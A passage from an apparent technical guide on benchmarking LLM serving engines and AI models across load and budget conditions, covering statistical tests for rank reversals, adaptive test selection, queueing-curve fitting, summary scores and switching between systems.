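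Requests within a load-test run share the same queues, so their results aren't independent and each run counts as one observation. Telling a real reversal from noise takes several pairs of runs, even when both systems in a pair get the same stream of requests and so face the same bursts. If the systems are equal, three pairs will all favour the same one a quarter of the time, while six pairs will do so only 3% of the time. Three pairs can be enough when the gap between the systems is far larger than the variation between runs, as it was between vLLM and SGLang near saturation.

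### Many conditions, many false reversals

An evaluator who tests enough conditions will find a reversal by chance. The table gives the probability of at least one false reversal between two systems when the tests are independent and each uses the 5% significance level. In the last column, system A has a real lead under one condition, and that lead is large enough that the test always detects it.

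| Conditions tested | Systems tied under all of them | A ahead under one, tied under the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 20% |
| 20 | 15% | 38% |
| 50 | 51% | 71% |

Comparing more systems has the same effect, because 20 systems form 190 pairs. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 conditions, each lead would have to be significant at the 0.25% level. In the worked example, the light-load lead passes but the heavy-load lead doesn't. So the evaluator can conclude that the ranking reversed if they had planned to compare those two loads, but the same data are only suggestive if they picked the two most striking loads out of 20.

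The correction can also reject real reversals, especially small ones. In Yang's first test of trained models against their base models, no crossing survived the correction, though larger tests later found clear ones. A suggestive result is therefore worth repeating under the same two conditions, with fresh tasks or new random arrivals. The repeat needs no correction for the original search, and it gives a fairer estimate of the gap because the most striking of many results is usually partly due to luck.

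### Why near-ties flip so easily

If two systems are exactly tied, which one scores higher is a coin toss each time, so their order changes between two conditions half the time. A small real lead doesn't help much. Suppose A's true lead is the same under both conditions and each measured lead has a standard error of 2 points:

| A's true lead | Chance that the measured order changes |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
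| 1 point | 43% |
| 2 points | 27% |
| 4 points | 4% |
| 6 points | 0.3% |

Most pairs of neighbours on a crowded leaderboard are in the upper rows, so a simple count of changed positions exaggerates the effect of load, as it did with longer inputs in *ATLAS*.

A small fault in the test data can also reverse the ranking of two nearly tied systems. In *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*, Upendra, Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn to make predictions about a database from a few solved examples. They added columns that revealed the answers in the examples but were missing from the questions. The added columns could reverse the order of two model variants even when the scores hardly changed on average.

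Upendra and colleagues count a reversal whenever the difference between two scores changes sign, unless the scores are within 0.000001 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. That margin excludes exact ties but is too small to exclude noise. They also repeated the count with larger margins.

Hariri and colleagues suggest reporting the probability that one model is better than another, or ranking models by the lower end of their margin of error. When scores are close, either is more informative than rank alone. Collecting more data is often impractical. If two agents disagree on 18% of tasks, as A and B did at light load, detecting a 1-point gap with 80% probability takes about 14,000 tasks. Few benchmarks are that large, and an operator choosing between two such agents would do better to compare their prices.

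## Which conditions should an evaluator test, and what should be reported?

An evaluator should test the range of conditions that users will meet, from light load to beyond the highest expected peak, and report which system leads in each part of that range. The evaluator should first test a few widely spaced conditions, then use most of the remaining runs where the leader is uncertain and a wrong choice would have serious consequences. Anyone who wants a single winner has to decide how much weight to give each condition, and different reasonable weights can put different systems first.

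Systems A and B from the first worked example illustrate the steps. A's mean time is 1/(10 − λ) and B's is 0.1 + 1/(12 − λ), so A is faster below about 6.4 requests a second and B is faster above that rate.

### Describe the operating range

The evaluator can start with the service's logs. Mondal and Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Workload Profiles for Large Language Model Serving*, define standard profiles for different uses of language models. Each profile covers input and output lengths, the form of the output, how much delay matters, the pattern of simultaneous requests and the reuse of cached text. An operator could sort its own logs under the same headings.

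The records should show how many requests arrive at each rate, as well as how many hours the service spends at that rate. Suppose 80% of requests arrive when the rate is 2 a second and 20% arrive during a peak of 8 a second. If each period lasts long enough for the queue to settle, A has the lower average delay, 0.200 seconds against 0.230. If the peak is 9 a second instead, B has the lower average, 0.247 seconds against 0.300.

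The peak of 9 requests a second lasts only about 5% of the time, because requests arrive much faster then. An evaluator who weighted the results at the two rates by time would get 0.171 seconds for A and 0.212 seconds for B, and would wrongly choose A.

Past records can also understate future peaks. If the old server was slow, users and agents that waited for its answers sent fewer requests than they would to a faster one.

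### Measure capacity before choosing loads

Anwar and Keshvadi overloaded vLLM to find its capacity, then chose five test rates from 0.30 to 2.40 requests a second. Similarly, in the server power consumption test from SPEC, an organisation that sets standard computer benchmarks, the tester finds the server's maximum throughput and then runs it at several lower loads.

Evaluators need to measure capacity again when the workload changes. vLLM kept up with 0.72 requests a second when prompts shared 90% of their text, but the same rate overloaded it when they shared none, because each prompt then needed about ten times as much processing. For longer prompts, Anwar and Keshvadi reduced the request rate to keep utilisation roughly constant, but prompts of 12,288 tokens still saturated both engines, which completed only 78% of the requests. Anwar and Keshvadi left that condition out of the comparison,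 which is sensible when studying the engines' speed, but an operator who expects such prompts would want to know that neither engine could keep up.

A calculation can sometimes rule out a system before anyone tests it. Liu calculated the limits of two ways to split a model with 671 billion parameters across 16 processors. The first is 2.4 times as fast for a single user but has memory for only about 70 requests at once, while the second has memory for about 644. An operator who expects 200 simultaneous requests can rule out the first. The second still needs a test, because these figures are calculated.

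### Equal load or equal utilisation

B is faster than A when both receive 8 requests a second, but A is slightly faster (0.500 seconds versus 0.517) when each runs at 80% of its own capacity. This is because B is then handling 9.6 requests a second.

An operator with a single server needs to compare the systems at equal load. Equal utilisation makes more sense for an operator who will buy enough servers to keep each at 80%. To serve 96 requests a second, that operator needs 12 copies of A or 10 of B. If the servers cost the same, B saves a sixth of the money and adds 17 milliseconds of delay. Spending as much on B as on 12 copies of A would buy 12 copies and cut the delay to 0.350 seconds. A ranking at equal utilisation is therefore incomplete without the number of machines or their price.

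### Start with a coarse grid

For A and B, an evaluator might test 2, 5, 8, 9 and 11 requests a second. The highest rate exceeds A's capacity, so testing it shows what happens if peak demand is higher than forecast.

Drawing straight lines between such widely spaced tests can misplace the crossover. If the evaluator had tested only 5 and 9 requests a second, straight lines through the exact delays would cross at 5.3, well below the true crossover at 6.4. MLCommons (2026), which runs the MLPerf benchmarks, avoids this in MLPerf Endpoints. Companies test their servers with several numbers of simultaneous requests, and the graph moves in steps between the measured points. The steps don't suggest performance that nobody measured, but they can locate a crossover only to within the gap between two tests.

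The evaluator should vary some conditions in the grid together. Suppose some requests take twice as long to process, which halves the capacities of A and B to 5 and 6 requests a second.

| Requests per second | Processing time | Mean time, A | Mean time, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | normal | 0.125 s | 0.200 s |
| 4 | normal | 0.167 s | 0.225 s |
| 2 | double | 0.333 s | 0.350 s |
| 4 | double | 1.000 s | 0.600 s |

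B leads A only when the load is higher and the requests are longer at the same time, so an evaluator who tested each change separately would find A ahead every time.

Testing every combination soon requires many conditions. Anwar and Keshvadi varied the request rate, the amount of shared text and the prompt length one at a time, which took 13 conditions. Testing all combinations of their five rates, five levels of sharing and three lengths would have taken 75. An evaluator can start with only a low and a high value of each factor, which takes eight conditions, and add more where the results differ from what the separate effects would predict.

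### Spend the remaining runs where they could change the decision

Another run is most useful where the evaluator might choose the wrong system and the mistake would matter. For any load, a rough measure is

expected loss = share of requests × difference in delay × chance of choosing the wrong system

At 7 requests a second, A and B differ by only 0.033 seconds, so even a 30% chance of picking the slower system adds an average of just 0.01 seconds per request. At 9 requests a second, they differ by 0.567 seconds, and a 5% chance of picking the slower one adds an average of 0.028 seconds. More runs at 9 requests a second may therefore be worthwhile, even though it is already fairly clear which system is faster there.

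An error in the capacity estimate can have an especially large effect near capacity. If A could handle only 9.2 requests a second, its mean time at 9 requests a second would be 5 seconds instead of 1. Results also vary most between runs near capacity. At 1.20 requests a second, vLLM's median time to first token was 3.0, 3.3 and 10.1 seconds in three runs with different random arrivals. At lower rates, its runs typically agreed to within about 8%.

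Statisticians have developed several methods for choosing tests or for using a few tests to rank systems over a whole range of conditions. The methods differ mainly in what they assume about the performance curves.

### A rule that names the best system for each condition

Ranking and selection is a set of statistical methods for finding the best of several simulated systems. Shen, Hong and Zhang (2017), in *Ranking and Selection with Covariates for Personalized Decision Making*, extended it to problems where the best choice depends on something the user can observe, called a covariate. In their main application, the covariates are a patient's characteristics and the choice is a treatment to prevent cancer of the oesophagus. For a server, the covariate could be the load, and the method would produce a rule for choosing the best system at each load.

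The evaluator first chooses δ, the smallest difference worth detecting, and the required probability of picking a system within δ of the best. The next step is to run every system a few times at a few chosen loads and measure the variance of the results, S². Each system then needs a total of

N = h²S²/δ²

runs at each of those loads, rounded up. The constant h depends on the number of systems, the chosen loads and the required probability. Finally, the evaluator fits a straight line to each system's results and picks the better line at any load of interest.

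If two systems are tested only at the two ends of the range, h is about 2.3 for a probability of 95%, provided there are enough early runs to measure the variance well. If S is 0.05 seconds and δ is 0.02, each system needs 34 runs at each end. Halving δ to 0.01 raises this to 136 runs.

Shen and colleagues prove that the procedure can guarantee the required probability either on average over the conditions that users meet or at every condition in the range. Under the average guarantee, the chance of error can be much higher during a rare peak, so an operator who cares about peaks should choose the guarantee for every condition. Another version of the procedure measures the variance separately at each load, which load tests need because their noise grows near capacity.

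The guarantee depends on the straight lines being correct, and for delay they usually aren't. Straight lines through the exact delays of A and B at 2 and 9 requests a second cross at 2.8, while the actual delays cross at 6.4. More runs at those two loads would not correct the error. The evaluator can fix this by using 1/(10 − λ) and 1/(12 − λ) as the covariates instead of λ, because each system's delay is exactly linear in these covariates. This requires a good estimate of both capacities.

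The proof also assumes normally distributed errors and independent runs. Giving both systems the same stream of requests makes their results dependent, so the guarantee doesn't formally apply to such paired comparisons, though pairing is usually still worthwhile.

### Searching for the load where the leader changes

Level-set estimation finds where a quantity is above or below a threshold. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos et al., 2013) presents an algorithm for problems such as mapping where a lake has too much algae, when each measurement uses time and battery power. To find where the ranking reverses, an evaluator can apply the algorithm to system A's delay minus system B's, with a threshold of zero.

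The algorithm uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby conditions tend to have similar results. The model uses the tests so far to estimate a likely range for the difference between A and B at every load, including untested ones. The algorithm classifies A as faster if the whole range is below zero, B as faster if the whole range is above zero, and otherwise leaves that load undecided.

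It then picks the most ambiguous load for the next test. The ambiguity of an undecided load is the distance from zero to the nearer end of its range. Suppose the early tests give these ranges:

| Requests per second | A's delay minus B's | Ambiguity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.10 to −0.02 s | | A is faster |
| 6 | −0.08 to +0.05 s | 0.05 | undecided, test next |
| 7 | −0.03 to +0.12 s | 0.03 | undecided |
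| 9 | +0.30 to +0.90 s | | B is faster |

The range is widest at 9 requests a second, but the algorithm doesn't test there again because B is already the clear leader. The algorithm doesn't account for how serious an error would be, so an evaluator may want to add runs at a peak load where an error would have serious consequences.

The evaluator sets a tolerance, ε, and an acceptable probability of error, δ. Gotovos and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of measurements the algorithm needs. With probability at least 1 − δ, it identifies the right leader at every load except possibly where the two systems are within ε of each other. For A and B, a tolerance of 0.02 seconds limits these possible mistakes to loads between about 5.9 and 6.8 requests a second. Halving the tolerance takes roughly four times as many measurements.

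The proof assumes that the evaluator already knows how smoothly the difference changes with load and that the noise is equally large at every load. Both assumptions are doubtful near capacity, where delays climb steeply and vary more between runs. Using the logarithm of the delay ratio instead of the difference would make the curve less steep without moving the crossover, but the noise would probably still be uneven.

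### Fitting a curve from queueing theory

Queueing theory can supply the shape of the curve, which reduces the number of tests. Yang, Ankenman and Nelson (2007), in *Efficient generation of cycle time‐throughput curves through simulation and metamodeling*, used this approach to estimate the mean time that products spend in a simulated factory. If x is throughput as a fraction of capacity, their curve has the form

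mean time = (c₀ + c₁x + … + cₜxᵗ) / (1 − x)ᵖ

where the evaluator estimates the coefficients and the power p from the data. The bottom of the fraction makes the time climb near capacity. A and B both fit this form exactly. A's mean time is 0.1/(1 − x) and B's is (0.183 − 0.1x)/(1 − x), where x is each system's own utilisation.

Yang, Ankenman and Nelson (2005), in *Estimation of Percentiles of Cycle Time in Manufacturing Simulation*, describe how to collect the data and extend the method to slow jobs. They begin with runs at both ends of the operating range and fit a first curve. They then add runs in batches, placing each where it should most reduce the average variance over the range, and stop when the estimate at the highest load is precise enough.

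They tested the method on a single-server queue with random arrivals, between 70% and 95% utilisation. Over 100 repetitions, the great majority of the estimated percentiles met the target of being within 5% of the true value. The method did less well when jobs arrived at regular intervals, especially at 95% utilisation. Its margins of error are approximate and lack the kind of proof that the other two methods have. A later paper, *Metamodeling for cycle time-throughput-product mix surfaces using progressive model fitting* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2007), lets the product mix vary as well as the throughput, which would help when two conditions interact.

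To compare two systems, an evaluator fits a curve of delay against load for each and finds where the curves cross. The standard error of the crossover is roughly the standard error of the difference in delay, divided by the rate at which that difference changes with load. For A and B, the difference grows by 0.046 seconds for each extra request a second near the crossover. If the standard error of the difference is 0.01 seconds, the 95% interval for the crossover runs from about 6.0 to 6.8 requests a second. Yang, Ankenman and Nelson's stopping rule is designed for precision at the highest load, so an evaluator mainly interested in the crossover should move some runs closer to it.

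Fitted curves work best for delay when the evaluator knows the capacities and the system behaves like a queue. Level-set estimation is safer when the shape of the curve is unknown, for instance when accuracy changes with a token budget. Ranking and selection is most useful over a short range where straight lines approximate the curves well.

### Adaptive testing of AI models

AI researchers have started to choose tests adaptively, but mostly to save money when testing under a single condition. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier results to choose which models to compare next and which prompts to use. This method ranked language models with about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget.

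*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a method close to level-set estimation to find prompts on which a model is likely to fail. Its Gaussian process starts from the results of earlier models, so it can predict that a new model will struggle with questions that similar models got wrong. *ProEval* needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to estimate a model's overall score to within 1%. The savings depend on having similar models to learn from, and the system gives no estimate if there are fewer than three. Because *ProEval* maps the failures of one model at a time, an evaluator looking for a rank reversal would have to adapt it to model the difference between two models.

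Adaptive testing can distort a comparison if each system gets different tests. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimated how many harmful prompts a model reliably refuses, and saved 54% to 84% of the budget by concentrating on the uncertain prompts. But according to the paper, if the software chooses prompts separately for two systems, part of the measured difference comes from the choice of prompts. It is safer to choose each test for its value to the comparison and give it to both systems.

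Ordinary margins of error can also be wrong when earlier results determine which data to collect next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) gives margins that are still valid for large samples in this case, and uses a language model's judgements so that fewer human ratings are needed.

### Confirm the result on fresh tasks

If the search finds a reversal, the evaluator should check it on tasks or random arrivals that were not used in the search. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked wording of a prompt often changed between evaluation conditions, and rankings were especially unstable with small budgets.

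For A and B, the evaluator could choose 5 and 8 requests a second for the final check, because both are some distance from the crossover. A should lead at 5 and B at 8, each by more than the measurement error. It is best to set aside tasks for this check at the start, since the search may use every task in a small benchmark.

### How to summarise a ranking that changes

A graph of each system's performance over the whole range is the most useful result to publish, because readers can apply it to their own load. Any single score depends on how the evaluator combines the conditions. Consider three common scores:

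- **Weighted average.** Each load counts in proportion to its share of requests.
- **Worst case.** Only the longest mean delay in the range counts.
- **Largest regret.** Regret is how much slower a system is than the best available system at the same load. This score takes the largest value in the range.

The table applies them when 80% of requests arrive at 2 a second and the rest at the peak rate. Each cell gives A's score, then B's, in seconds.

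| Peak rate | Weighted average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 a second | 0.167, 0.220 (A wins) | 0.333, 0.300 (B wins) | 0.033, 0.075 (A wins) |
| 8 a second | 0.200, 0.230 (A wins) | 0.500, 0.350 (B wins) | 0.150, 0.075 (B wins) |
| 9 a second | 0.300, 0.247 (B wins) | 1.000, 0.433 (B wins) | 0.567, 0.075 (B wins) |

The weighted average is right for an operator who knows the pattern of demand and cares equally about every second of delay. It can be sensitive to the weights. With a peak of 8, B would have the lower average delay if more than a third of the requests arrived during the peak. The worst case suits a service that has promised a maximum delay, but it doesn't measure how the systems perform the rest of the time.

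Largest regret is useful when nobody knows how often each load will occur. However, adding a third system can reverse the order of the first two. Suppose system C takes 1 second at a rate of 2 and 0.1 seconds at a peak of 7. C is a poor choice overall, but it sets a new best time at the peak, which raises A's largest regret to 0.233 and B's to 0.200. B now ranks above A.

A short summary can avoid these choices by naming the leader in each part of the range. For the crossover interval above, it would read, "A is faster below 6.0 requests a second, B is faster above 6.8, and the data don't show which is faster in between." This is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unordered.

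Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, produce partial orders for language models. They used about 55,000 human judgements of which of two answers was better. Each model i has a quality θᵢ(x) that changes in a straight line with x, a feature of the prompt such as its length. The probability that people prefer model j to model i is

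exp(θⱼ(x)) / (exp(θⱼ(x)) + exp(θᵢ(x)))

In an example with five older models, the estimated ranking changed with prompt length, but the margins of error widened for longer prompts. Beyond a certain length, the estimates were too uncertain to rank several models, so the method left them unordered. Its margins hold for all the models at once, which guards against false reversals when comparing many pairs. Two straight lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, so a predicted crossing beyond the tested lengths is not evidence of a reversal.

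### What to publish with the scores

Readers also need enough detail to tell which conditions the evaluator actually tested. Anwar and Keshvadi recommend taking the settings from the engine's start-up log, because an engine may choose some settings according to the hardware. They also recommend reporting throughput alongside delay and, whenever a system is saturated, the length of the test, because delay then depends on both throughput and test length.

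They advise reporting both the median and the 95th percentile. With default settings, the gap between vLLM and SGLang became significant at 0.72 requests a second on the 95th percentile, but not until 1.20 on the median. Reporting only the median would have made vLLM's problems seem to start at a load 1.7 times as high.

For tests with a token budget, evaluators should report unfinished answers separately from wrong ones, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model needs more tokens or doesn't know the answer. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave Qwen and DeepSeek models the same limit of 2,048 tokens on competition mathematics. The Qwen models gave no final answer in 49 of 450 responses, compared with 5 of 300 for the DeepSeek models. When the DeepSeek models attempted the same questions with 8,192 tokens, the limit no longer cut off any response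 before its final answer.

### Fix the limit, remove it or vary it

A benchmark with one fixed limit is cheap to run, and its results are easy to compare over time. It is a good design when users face that limit, but otherwise the limit can be hard to defend. Buchanan and colleagues call a fixed resource budget "an arbitrary operating point" because extra time removed most of the gap between two harnesses.

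Removing the time limit, as Terminal-Bench 4.0 nearly does by allowing eight hours, helps evaluators judge capability but not choose a system that must meet a deadline.

Varying the limit serves both purposes but requires more runs. Buchanan and colleagues recommend checking that every task is feasible within the standard limit and then testing how sensitive the results are to it, which is a reasonable compromise for a public leaderboard. An evaluator could run every agent at the standard limit and only the leading ones at several others. This risks missing an agent that does badly at the standard limit but would lead at another, so the evaluator should also test a few lower-ranked agents at the other limits.

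An evaluator can often test many time or token limits with one long run, by recording when each agent solves each task and working out the agent's score at every shorter limit. This doesn't work for an agent that changes its approach when it knows its limit. It also doesn't work for request load, because the queue changes when requests arrive faster.

Light-load tests can take up most of the time in a load study. Anwar and Keshvadi planned about 33 hours of runs. The runs that varied the amount of shared text accounted for 20 of those hours but only 8% of the requests, because requests arrived slowly. Since results vary less at light load, an evaluator with a small budget could shorten such runs and use the time to repeat tests near capacity.

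### One system or a switch between two

If the ranking reverses within the operating range, an operator could use each system where it is faster. Shen and colleagues point out that choosing a system after observing the condition is, on average, at least as good as choosing one in advance. If 20% of requests arrive during a peak of 8 requests a second, using A at light load and B at the peak gives an average delay of 0.170 seconds, compared with 0.200 for A alone. If the peak is 9 requests a second, the average is 0.187 seconds, compared with 0.247 for B alone.

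These savings assume that switching takes no time. Anwar and Keshvadi found that restarting an engine took 136 seconds for vLLM and 157 for SGLang, even with the machine already running. Suppose an operator replaces A with B on the same machine shortly before the peak, when 2 requests arrive each second, and the switch takes 136 seconds. In that time 272 requests queue up, and B needs another 27 seconds to clear them. The switch adds about 22,000 seconds of waiting across all requests. At a peak of 8 requests a second, B saves 1.2 seconds of total waiting for each second the peak lasts, so the peak would have to last about five hours to make up for the switch.

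The operator could keep A and B running on separate machines and redirect requests immediately, but two machines could also share the load. If two copies of A each take half of the 8 requests a second, the mean time is 0.167 seconds, less than half of B's 0.350. Keeping a second system ready for the peak makes sense only if it has other work the rest of the time or costs little while idle.

Switching is most attractive when it only means changing a setting, as with speculative decoding or a factory's dispatching rule. In MLPerf Endpoints, companies can tune their settings separately for each point on the curve, so an operator who keeps the same settings all day may match the published performance at only one of those points.

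A switch also needs a margin around the crossover, or small changes in load will trigger it repeatedly. The operator could change from A to B when the rate rises above 7 requests a second, and back to A when it falls below 6. Between those rates, using the slower system adds at most 0.033 seconds per request.

The operator should test the switching rule as a separate system, including its mistakes and delays, and compare it with the best single system. For example, the budget-aware router for language models did slightly worse on new questions than always using GPT-OSS 20B.
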